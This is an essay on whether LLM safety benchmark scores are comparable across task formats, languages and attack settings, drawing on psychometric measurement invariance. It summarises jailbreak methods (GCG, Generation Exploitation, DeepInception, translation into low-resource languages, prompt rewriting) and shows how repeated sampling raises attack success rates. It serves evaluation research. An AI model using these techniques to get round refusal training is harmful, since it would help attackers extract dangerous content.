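# Whether Safety Benchmarks Measure the Same Thing Across Task Formats and Languages

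## Attack success rates and what comparing them assumes

A safety benchmark is a set of harmful prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Researchers send the prompts to a language model and report the percentage of replies that break the rule. Others use these percentages to compare different models, old and new versions of a model, languages such as English and Hindi, or task formats such as direct questions and translation requests. Every such comparison assumes that a given percentage means the same thing in both cases.

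In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same 1,357 harmful texts as part of everyday tasks. Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced harmful output in 95.6% of its translations but 74.0% of its summaries, as scored by the same program. The lower rate could mean that Qwen3 is more careful when it summarizes, or that a summary drops the detail that made the text dangerous, even if the model takes no extra care. An older experiment found the opposite order. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) report that Google's Gemini summarized 28 of 100 harmful documents and translated only 4. They counted whether the model did the task or refused, while Chu and colleagues counted whether the output was harmful, so the results may differ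 because of the models or only because of the scoring.

Both teams suspect that the difference between tasks comes from refusal training, the stage at which developers teach a model that can already follow instructions to decline harmful requests, largely by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Fu and colleagues think this stage concentrates on questions and answers, while the training that makes models useful also covers translation, summarization and many other tasks. Chu and colleagues think refusal training targets harmful tasks, whereas "translate this document" is a harmless task even when the document is harmful. If either explanation is right, models really do behave differently across tasks, which one cannot tell from the percentages alone.

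An *item* is one test prompt and its scoring rule. The *judge* is the person, language model or program that scores a response as safe or unsafe. The program can be as simple as a search for phrases like "I'm sorry". The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts for which the judge scores the model's response as unsafe. Some papers call it the jailbreak success rate. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or procedure designed to get around refusal training. *Task framing* is what the tester asks the model to do with the harmful content, such as summarize, translate or classify it, or write code for it. *Answer format* is the form the response must take: free text, a chosen option, or an agent's actions.

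The *construct* is the attribute researchers want the percentage to measure, here some kind of safety, which nobody observes directly. A *latent trait* represents the construct in a statistical model. The analyst estimates it from the pattern of responses, and higher values mean a safer system. Researchers do not agree on the construct, so the same refusal can count in a model's favor in one study and against it in another. Chu and colleagues cite a professional code that requires human translators to refuse dangerous material, and they hold models to the same standard. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) treats refusing to translate a harmful question as an error, because translation is a legitimate task.

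### What a comparison of two rates claims

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, gives the most careful account of what comparing attack success rates requires. It starts with a made-up case in which a new jailbreak has a success rate of 0.65 and an old one 0.40 on the same system. People who publish such figures want to conclude that the new jailbreak works better. That conclusion depends on an inference about prompts and replies they never saw, and on a judgment about what "better" means.

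Medicine has the same problem but handles it more carefully. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, but the first figure is survival after two years and the second is survival after three. No one would accept that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part, because the two figures estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people often make this mistake when they compare ASRs, and don't notice because both numbers have the same name.

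Their argument starts from the premise that an attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attack reaches its goal. That probability has no definite value until someone has fixed four things. The first is the population of goals, meaning the harmful things an attacker might want. The second is the set of conditions, which covers how the attacker may prompt, what access and resources the attacker has, and how the tester has configured the system. The third is a rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single verdict, and the fourth is a criterion for an undesirable response. If any of these changes, the ASR estimates a different quantity, even if the model's weights are identical.

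This implies a requirement they call conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two underlying quantities must bear on the conclusion. Someone who wants to know whether translation is riskier than summarization has to vary the task framing, but must keep the goals, the number of attempts and the scoring rule the same, or the difference will partly reflect changes in those. The last premise is measurement validity, which means that the observed scores must track the quantities they are meant to estimate. When both requirements hold, they say, the comparison is meaningful.

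The premises are close to definitions and hard to dispute, but practice often falls short of them. Comparisons between goals are one example. Papers often report that a model is weaker on, say, adult content than on hate speech, but no one has calibrated how hard the prompts in the two categories are. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in the other. They allow one exception. If each set of prompts is a fair sample of what users ask in that category, the rates describe real use, whatever the difficulty.

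Many jailbreaks have adjustable settings, such as the template, the number of conversation rounds or the number of worked examples in the prompt. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that attack success rate (ASR) varies substantially across these settings for two families of attack on three open models, and that papers usually report only one setting or a handful. It proposes reporting the best ASR along with its difference from the average over all the settings tried.

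### Repeated attempts

With the number of attempts, the problem reduces to arithmetic. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a certain prompt with probability p each time, and the tester counts the prompt as a success for the attacker if any one of K answers is unsafe. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% over ten attempts and 64% over fifty (1 − 0.98^50). A benchmark that allows one attempt and a benchmark that allows fifty would report very different attack success rates for the same model, and both would be correct.

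Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that only varies the settings by which a model picks its words, had a reported ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. GCG, a well-known jailbreak that searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt, got 0.31. But Generation Exploitation drew 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer per prompt. Over 392 independent attempts, a prompt with a 1% chance of success will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may well be the stronger method, but we can't conclude that from these two numbers. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts per prompt, using 392 of the 500 strings it generates during its search.

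The group also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They took 160 unmodified prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks, gave each to Llama 2 7B fifty times at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is), and counted a prompt as a success if any answer was unsafe. The ASR was 0.83. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88 on the same model, and a single attempt with the unmodified prompts reached 0.31. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of a jailbreak's apparent effectiveness could come from repeated attempts.

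Applying the single-prompt formula to a whole benchmark requires care because p differs between items. Suppose a benchmark has a one-attempt ASR of 2%. If every item has a 2% chance of getting an unsafe answer, fifty attempts raise the ASR to 64%. If one item in fifty always gets an unsafe answer and the others never do, the ASR stays at 2%. Every value in between is also possible, so no correction factor can convert a one-attempt rate into a fifty-attempt rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 until the most extreme settings, but the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer in 49 attempts climbed, because many prompts had moved from practically no chance of an unsafe answer to a small one.

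*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the effect can get. It tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful questions, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every question once by always choosing its most probable next word, then 10,000 times with random sampling. The table gives the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

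| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If Phi-4 had a 1.0% chance of answering each question harmfully, 10,000 samples per question would have produced a harmful answer to practically all of them. They did so for 27.1%, so for most questions the chance must be far smaller, or zero. The number of samples also changes how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B answers fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when there are few samples, but more after about 1,000 per question. The right ranking depends on whether the concern is an ordinary user who asks once or an attacker who automates repeated attempts.

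Rankings of attacks can reverse in the same way. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on Vicuna, an older open model: DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, and a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt. When DeepInception got one answer and rewriting got up to 25, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception 32%. When each got at most five answers, DeepInception had a success rate of 66% and rewriting 16%. The second test also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal. The team ran that test only once, on 50 requests.

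Repeating a request gives both the model and the judge more chances to make a mistake. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of the 50 requests 100 times in plain wording, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 100%. A language model following a written rubric gave 50%, and one informal reading by hand gave roughly 42%. Some of the answers that the phrase-matching judge counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

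### Reliable, valid, comparable

People who distrust a benchmark score may have quite different complaints in mind, and the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

A score is *reliable* if measuring again gives nearly the same result. Larsen (2025) tested this in *The Instability of Safety* with 876 harmful prompts, four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A judge labeled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single answer matched the label from many answers 92.5% of the time. Unstable labels were most common where the harm is open to dispute. They affected 89.3% of copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

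Such flips affect an overall rate less than the verdict on a single prompt, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. The choice of items often matters more. With 50 items and a true rate of 50%, random sampling of items gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so two models with the same true rate could easily differ by ten points by chance. More items and repeated runs reduce this noise, and confidence intervals show how large it is.

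An exact definition and agreement between judges do not establish *validity*, which is whether the score measures the construct. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which an undesirable response is defined as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is exact and any two judges would agree on every reply, but it has nothing to do with safety.

Flaws in real benchmarks are less visible, and sometimes they are in the prompts themselves. The 160 prompts mentioned above include ten on forbidden political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against the OpenAI policy that was supposed to forbid them. They found that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several only ask whether the model can do something, so truthfully answering yes raises a model's ASR even though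 it has done nothing harmful.

The judge can also be wrong. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues studied translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and keeps the best-scoring reply. Over three models, the search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, the highest rate among eight attacks. The language model with the rubric counted 2.7%, the lowest rate. The team then read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, so the phrase search counts it as a successful attack. A stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate, though. On DeepInception, a third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes in 150 cases where the rubric judge found 56, and without independent human labels we can't tell how many of the 56 were real successes.

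Labels of "safe" can also be misleading. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that the main judge had marked as not harmful, all from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model had backed out because of the language or failed to produce anything usable. Whether those answers belong in a safety score depends on what the score is meant to measure. They gave a malicious user no help, which is one possible meaning of safety, but they are no evidence that the model would refuse if it were better at the language. In larger models, refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9% of the not-harmful answers, so the same label covers a different mix of behavior.

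*Comparability* across conditions is a further matter: does the same level of safety produce the same expected score in both? Psychometricians call the formal version of this condition measurement invariance. Chouldechova and colleagues treat failures of it as a kind of invalidity, which is fair enough, but it is worth a name of its own, because a judge can be equally accurate in two conditions and still make them incomparable. Let α be the true share of unsafe responses. The judge flags some fraction of the truly unsafe ones (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some fraction of the safe ones (its false positive rate, FPR). The ASR to expect is then

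TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the paper's example, two systems are equally safe, with a true attack success rate (α) of 0.5, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. However, it misses more successful attacks on system A and wrongly flags more failed attacks on system B. True and false positive rates of 0.76 and 0.16 for A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for B, reproduce the paper's result, an expected ASR of 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. Testing more prompts would only make this false 14-point difference look more certain.

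Judge accuracy also seems to vary between models outside the worked example. The developers of one set of attacks noticed that both of their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also reported that a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want studies to report judge accuracy separately for each model and each jailbreak, which they rarely do.

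Part of the gap between Qwen3's attack success rates on translation and summarization could come from the automatic judge. Chu and colleagues chose OpenAI's moderation tool as their judge after testing several programs on 600 responses that people had labelled, and the better ones were right about 80% of the time. In follow-up experiments that varied the length and proportion of harmful text, they used human labels instead, because those features can make automatic judges less accurate. Summaries are also shorter than translations. Another part of the gap could come from the task itself, if even a compliant summary leaves out the dangerous detail.

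Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure everywhere is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. It is not sufficient because the same procedure can measure different things. If a developer trains a new model on text that includes the benchmark, rerunning the benchmark no longer measures what it measured on the old model. It is not necessary because a fair comparison sometimes requires different procedures. A test for toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs one definition of toxicity but separate prompts and scoring for English and French. This second point conflicts with much multilingual benchmarking, where translating the same prompts word for word is considered the cautious option. It also leaves a gap in the argument, because when the procedures differ, showing that the scores are comparable takes data on how the items behave.

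### What pass-or-fail scoring leaves out

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) reduce safety to pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and asks readers to treat the exact counts as indicative, but pass-or-fail benchmarks would still be the majority even if many had been miscoded.

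Pass-or-fail scoring counts a vague hint and a complete set of instructions equally. If one task framing tends to draw out hints and another full instructions, two equal attack success rates hide a large difference in harm. Yu and colleagues add that the rates have no fixed reference point, such as the freezing point of water on a thermometer. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, and only 38% of the benchmarks tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues recommend that developers state which harm they mean to measure and whose values define it, record the exact version of the model, judge and prompts, and report an "observed frequency" instead of a probability.

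They also want benchmark rates weighted by how often each kind of query occurs in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refuses similar shares of test prompts about self-harm (97.8%) and hate (95.1%), but in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm accounts for about 0.05% of queries and hate for 0.14%. Multiplying failure rates by prevalence gives roughly 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate. This calculation assumes that test prompts are as hard as real ones, which Chouldechova and colleagues doubt, so it improves the weights but does not solve the measurement problem.

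An overall ASR also does not show which items a model failed. Two models with an ASR of 20% may have failed on the same items, in which case it is at least plausible that both scores reflect one trait, or on entirely different items, in which case they have little in common besides the score. The same applies when one model is tested under two task framings, such as translation and summarization. If the items that are hardest to answer safely are the same in both, the two versions of the test may well measure the same thing, with one more severe than the other. If the order of difficulty differs, a difference in rates cannot be interpreted so simply. Researchers can distinguish these cases if the item-by-item results have been kept.

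## Measurement invariance and multigroup factor analysis

Psychometricians worked out the exact form of measurement invariance long before anyone tested language models. It requires respondents with the same level of the trait to have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, writes it as

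F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

and credits the definition to Mellenbergh (1989). Here x stands for the item scores, w for the latent trait, v for whatever divides respondents into groups, such as sex, country or language, and F for the probability distribution. If we already know how safe a language model is, learning that the prompts were in Hindi should not change the scores we expect from it.

Measurement invariance does not require equal averages. In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress that invariant scores are comparable but not necessarily equal. If a language model is less safe in Hindi than in English, an invariant benchmark should show a higher ASR in Hindi. A bad translation breaks invariance, and so does a judge that makes more mistakes in one language. Equal ASRs therefore don't prove invariance, because a more lenient judge in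 Hindi could hide the model's lower safety in that language.

A finding of invariance applies only to the groups that were compared. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once they are also split by age. Similarly, a benchmark could be invariant between English and Hindi for language models as a whole but not for small models.

Meredith also argues that failures of invariance probably depend on latent variables that the test's makers never meant to measure. For safety benchmarks, competence is an obvious candidate, since poor summaries and failed answers in Hindi can lower the ASR even if the model is no more cautious.

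### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Nobody observes the trait, so no one can check the definition directly. Multigroup factor analysis replaces it with a narrower claim that data can contradict. It assumes that each item score depends on the trait in a straight line:

y = ν + λη + ε

The trait is η. The intercept ν is the expected score when the trait is zero, and the loading λ is how much that score changes when the trait rises by one unit. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the item. Each item has its own intercept, loading and residual variance, all of which can differ between groups. Analysts first let them differ, then constrain them to be equal across groups, one kind at a time.

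| Level | What the groups share | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | As for scalar, and average pass/fail scores |

Configural invariance requires only that the items group into the same factors in every language or task format. If ten items reflect one trait in English but two separate traits in Hindi, configural invariance fails and the comparison can't proceed.

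With metric invariance, one unit of the trait means the same thing in both groups. An analyst could then test whether safety rises equally fast with model size in English and in Hindi. They could not yet tell in which language the models are safer, because the intercepts may differ, which would give two models with the same trait level different expected scores. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied researchers don't go on to test strict invariance, since it adds nothing to the comparison of trait averages when scores are continuous. Pass-or-fail scores need different treatment, as the section on thresholds below explains.

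### Testing one level against the next

Each level adds constraints to the previous one, so the models are *nested*. Adding constraints cannot improve the fit, so the analyst tests whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain. The traditional measure of misfit is a chi-square statistic. The analyst subtracts the looser model's statistic from the stricter model's and compares the difference with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of constraints added.

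*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) measures how threatening people find AI in three areas of application. Forcing the loadings to be equal across the areas raised chi-square by 26.2 on 16 degrees of freedom (p = .052), which is narrowly acceptable. Forcing the intercepts to be equal as well raised it by another 32.6 on 16 degrees of freedom (p = .008), so scalar invariance failed. One item about decision-making caused the failure. With that item's intercept free to vary, the increase was 21.3 on 14 degrees of freedom (p = .094), and the averages could be compared.

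In large samples, the chi-square test rejects invariance even when the differences between groups are trivial. Most researchers therefore also look at changes in two fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factor model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is the best value. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, give the usual rule for samples above 300, which comes from simulations by Chen. Invariance fails if CFI drops by more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. A third index, SRMR, can be used instead of RMSEA.

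*Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* acknowledges that there is no consensus on these conventional cutoffs. For items with a few ordered answers, *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* uses much stricter limits at the scalar step, allowing a CFI drop of at most 0.002 and an RMSEA rise of at most 0.01. A CFI drop of 0.005 would fail this stricter limit but pass the earlier one.

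Comparisons between languages often support metric invariance (equal loadings) but not scalar invariance (equal intercepts). In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, constraining loadings to be equal across Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples lowered CFI by at most 0.007 on any scale. Constraining intercepts to be equal lowered it by between 0.023 and 0.061. The researchers could therefore compare correlations across the two samples but had reason to be cautious about comparing averages.

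### When full invariance fails

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data. Analysts can instead settle for *partial invariance*, letting parameters differ across groups for the items that need it and holding the rest equal. By convention, two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found this insufficient and a more recent simulation that found it adequate under various conditions. Item-level tests are still needed to identify the non-invariant items. Partial invariance also only permits comparing trait levels estimated by the factor model. Raw averages still include the non-invariant items, so a benchmark with partial invariance should not report plain ASRs as if they were comparable across groups.

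*Approximate invariance* is another way to relax the requirement. A Bayesian analysis assumes in advance that the difference between two loadings or intercepts is probably close to zero, rather than exactly zero. With a prior variance of 0.01, about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. Zercher and colleagues tested both exact and approximate invariance on three survey questions about tolerance, equality and care for nature. Their 173,071 respondents formed 90 groups, one for each of 15 European countries in each of six survey rounds. They could compare averages for 37 groups with the exact method and 73 with the approximate method.

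A related method, *alignment*, assumes that most parameters are equal across groups and a few are not, and finds the group averages that minimize the remaining differences in those parameters. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, used it on a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions. Metric invariance held, scalar invariance failed, and a partial model did not converge. Alignment worked for only two of the four aspects of trust. The new ranking correlated 0.971 with the published one, yet 62 of the 68 places changed position, by a median of three ranks and at most 15. Most of this change came from dropping the other two aspects, which on its own also moved 62 places. Aligning the remaining scores then moved 36, typically by one rank.

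Approximate methods work best when differences are small and cancel out across items and groups. Leitgöb and colleagues warn against relying on them when differences are large or systematic. This is a problem for safety benchmarks, because changing the task from answering to summarizing could easily shift nearly every item in the same direction.

### Thresholds for pass-or-fail items

A straight line is a poor description of an item with only two outcomes, since it eventually predicts probabilities below zero or above one. The standard solution is to imagine a continuous response behind the observed one. Call it y*, a model's inclination to respond safely to a given prompt:

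y* = λη + ε

The judge records a safe response if y* exceeds a *threshold* τ and an unsafe one if it doesn't. The threshold replaces the intercept, and a higher threshold makes the item harder to pass. If ε has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a safe response is

Φ((λη − τ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The residual standard deviation, σ, now affects the ASR. For a language model with a trait level of zero and an item with a threshold of −1, the chance of an unsafe response is 16% if σ is 1 and 25% if σ is 1.5. The trait, the loading and the threshold are the same in both cases, so the ASR rises by nine percentage points only because other influences on the response are stronger.

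*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that comparing averages of observed scores requires strict invariance, meaning equal residual variances as well as equal loadings and thresholds. This applies to attack success rates, which are averages of pass-or-fail scores. Scalar invariance is not enough, although many guides say it is. In the paper's simulations, two groups had the same average trait, but three of ten items had a residual variance 2.25 times as large in one group as in the other. A standard test at the 5% level falsely found a difference in up to 18% of runs, and the error became more frequent with larger groups.

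Pass-or-fail items also make the steps harder to separate. The formula depends only on λ/σ and τ/σ, so if σ is free to vary between groups, it can absorb any difference in the loadings. Constraining the loadings to be equal then doesn't worsen the fit, so the metric step can't test whether they are equal. Analysts have to test loadings and thresholds together. To compare estimated trait averages, they must also assume that enough residual variances are equal.

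Tse and colleagues show, however, that when items have three or more ordered outcomes, scalar invariance is enough to compare averages of the trait, though still not raw scores. *Implications of Alternative Parameterizations in Structural Equation Models for Longitudinal Categorical Variables* describes one way to do this for repeated measurements. It uses the distance between the first two thresholds as a fixed unit, which is impossible for an item with two outcomes because it has only one threshold. A judge that distinguishes refusal, partial help and full compliance, as Larsen's did, therefore allows comparisons that a pass-or-fail judge does not.

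### What a shift and a weaker loading do to the gap

An invented example shows how much these parameters can affect ASRs. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 is a probability of 50% and a logit of −2 is about 12%. Suppose one trait governs safety in both chat and summarization, and all items in a format are alike. The logit of an unsafe response is −2.0 minus the trait in chat and −0.5 minus the trait in summarization. Two language models have trait levels of +1 and −1, so the first is safer.

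| Format | ASR at trait +1 | ASR at trait −1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (−2.0 − trait) | 5% | 27% | 22 points |
| Summarization (−0.5 − trait) | 18% | 62% | 44 points |
| Summarization with a weaker loading (−0.5 − 0.3 × trait) | 31% | 45% | 14 points |

Only the intercept has changed in the second row. The models are still two units apart on the trait and in logits, but the gap in percentage points has doubled because a given change in the logit moves the probability most near 50% and least near 0% or 100%. Someone who saw only the ASRs might conclude that summarization reveals differences between models that chat hides, when the difference in safety is the same in both.

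In the third row, the trait's weight has also fallen to 0.3. The gap is now 0.6 logits, or 14 points, which makes the models look more alike than they are. The lower weight also changes which model's ASR rises more after the switch to summarization. With equal weights, the safer model's ASR rises by 13 points and the other's by 35, but with the weaker weight the increases are 26 and 18.

Both versions of summarization rank the two models correctly, as any positive weight would, but a smaller weight makes the order harder to detect. With 100 independent items per format, the gap between the models is about 4.5 standard errors in chat, 7 in summarization with the full weight, and 2 in summarization with the reduced weight.

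Comparing ASRs from different formats can rank models in the wrong order. A third model with a trait level of 0 has an ASR of 38% in summarization, while the model at −1 has an ASR of 27% in chat. A table comparing these figures would rank the model at −1 first, even though it is less safe.

### The same models in every format

Researchers developed multigroup analysis to compare groups of different people, such as Germans and Americans. Safety benchmarks usually test the same language models across formats, such as chat, summarization and translation, or across languages, such as English and Hindi, so the results are repeated measurements of one set of respondents. A standard multigroup test would wrongly treat twenty models in two formats as forty unrelated respondents. It would also discard the most useful information, which is how each model's behavior in one format relates to its behavior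 in the other.

Psychologists who follow the same people over time have the right tools for this. In a study of psychological distress among older people in China, *Factor structure and longitudinal measurement invariance of the K6* puts both survey years into a single factor model and lets the residuals of the same question correlate between years. For safety items, the counterpart is a model with one factor for each format:

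- The chat items load on a chat factor and the summarization items on a summarization factor, and the two factors may correlate.
- The residuals of the same harmful text may also correlate across formats, because a language model could be unusually wary of one text for reasons that have nothing to do with its general safety.

The correlation between the factors, ρ, shows how similarly the two formats rank models by safety. When ρ is close to 1, the rankings are nearly the same, even if ASR differs between formats. If ρ is well below 1, the rankings differ and the two sets of scores do not measure a single trait. Even when ρ is fairly high, some pairs of models will be ordered differently. If both factors are normally distributed, two randomly chosen models will be in the same order in both formats with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 67% for a correlation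 of 0.5.

The factor correlation is a better guide than the correlation between raw ASRs, which random error pulls toward zero. If each format's ASRs had a reliability of 0.8, the two formats' ASRs would correlate at only about 0.8 even if their factors were identical. But a high factor correlation does not establish invariance. In the invented example, the correlation is exactly 1 in both versions of summarization, despite the shifted intercept and the weaker loading. The factor correlation is also difficult to estimate because it takes a good number of language models.

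Repeated measurement also helps to interpret shifts that affect all items. Suppose that one set of models had answered in chat and a different set in summarization. The change in the intercept from −2.0 to −0.5 could then mean either that summarization is a more severe test or that the second set of models is less safe by 1.5 units, because −2.0 − (trait − 1.5) equals −0.5 − trait. No amount of data from independent groups could distinguish the two explanations without an outside assumption, such as that a few items behave alike in both formats.

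When the same models answer in both formats, any shift in scores must come from the format, including its prompts and its judge, because the models' weights did not change between the two tests. This inference is less certain in studies of people, because people do change between measurements. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* notes that several widely used depression scales measured differently from one assessment to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether a lower score means that patients have improved.

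The interpretation of the shift still depends on how the construct is defined. If safety is a single property of a language model, the shift means that summarization items are harder to pass, but if "safety when summarizing" is a separate property, it may mean that models have less of that property. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, so whoever reports the result has to choose one and defend it.

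Not everyone treats differences between formats as a question of invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires invariance for comparisons between humans and language models, and between language models when the claim is about the construct. It treats comparisons between prompt variants as a matter of reliability. That seems right for five paraphrases of one question, where any difference is a nuisance. It fits less well when researchers report the difference between translation and summarization as a finding about safety, because they are interpreting the difference rather than averaging over it.

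### Traits by methods

Campbell and Fiske proposed a simpler check in 1959 that needs only a table of correlations. The tester measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates all the scores with one another. For safety benchmarks, the traits could be caution about weapons and caution about hate speech, and the methods could be chat and summarization. Caution about weapons in chat should correlate strongly with caution about weapons in summarization, and less strongly with caution about hate speech, even when both scores come from chat. If the second correlation is higher, the scores reflect the format more than the kind of harm.

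*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, lists all the criteria. Repeated measurements of one trait by one method should correlate most strongly. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate less strongly than these, but more strongly than measurements of different traits, whether or not those share a method.

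The table is easier to produce than a factor model but detects less. Correlations don't depend on averages, so they stay the same when every intercept shifts. The table can show that two formats rank the models similarly, but not that an ASR of 20% means the same in both.

*EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression prediction, reports such a result. Its traits are nine symptoms, its methods are five protocols, and its scores record whether a symptom could be assessed at all. Scores for the same symptom under different protocols correlated 0.74 on average, compared with 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Different symptoms were much harder to tell apart in the Chinese-language data, where these correlations were 0.84 and 0.51, than in the English-language data, where they were 0.55 and 0.05. But the Chinese and English data also differed in their sources, questionnaires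 and participants, so *EviDial* makes no claim about invariance between the languages. Giving the same prompts to the same language models in both languages avoids most of these differences.

The choice of methods needs care with language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) correlated scores from two personality questionnaires. It counted a trait as distinct if the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for that trait exceeded the trait's correlations with different traits by more than 0.40 on average. But both questionnaires ask for agreement with short statements, so a habit of answering such statements in a certain way could affect both sets of scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same logic to a more varied set of 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks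 for different concepts.

Method effects can be large. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They assigned each model five personas and expressed each persona, task instruction, question and set of answer symbols in five equivalent ways. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols changed the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of the questions, these superficial changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did.

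### Trying it on language models

The best-known attempt to test invariance with language models stopped before the multigroup stage. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) examined whether the BFI-2, a 60-statement questionnaire designed for people, measures the same five personality traits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model filled it in 100 times, each time as a different fictional person. Without these personas, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis.

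Sühr and colleagues then fitted the standard factor models to each language model separately, counting a fit as acceptable if the CFI was at least 0.95 and the RMSEA at most 0.06. None of the fits came close to meeting these criteria. With one factor per trait, the average CFI ranged from 0.47 to 0.78. Forcing parameters to be equal between groups can only worsen the fit, so there was no point in going on to a multigroup analysis, which they say they could not run.

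People's answers missed the criteria too. With one factor per trait, their CFI was 0.79, hardly better than GPT-4's. With a more realistic factor model that had three sub-traits per trait, the human CFI rose to 0.90, while no language model got above 0.61. When a factor for the general tendency to agree was added, the fit was acceptable or nearly acceptable for the human data, but the estimation failed to converge for the language models. So the evidence that the questionnaire works differently for language models is good, but it comes more from these richer factor models and the pattern of loadings than from the missed cutoffs.

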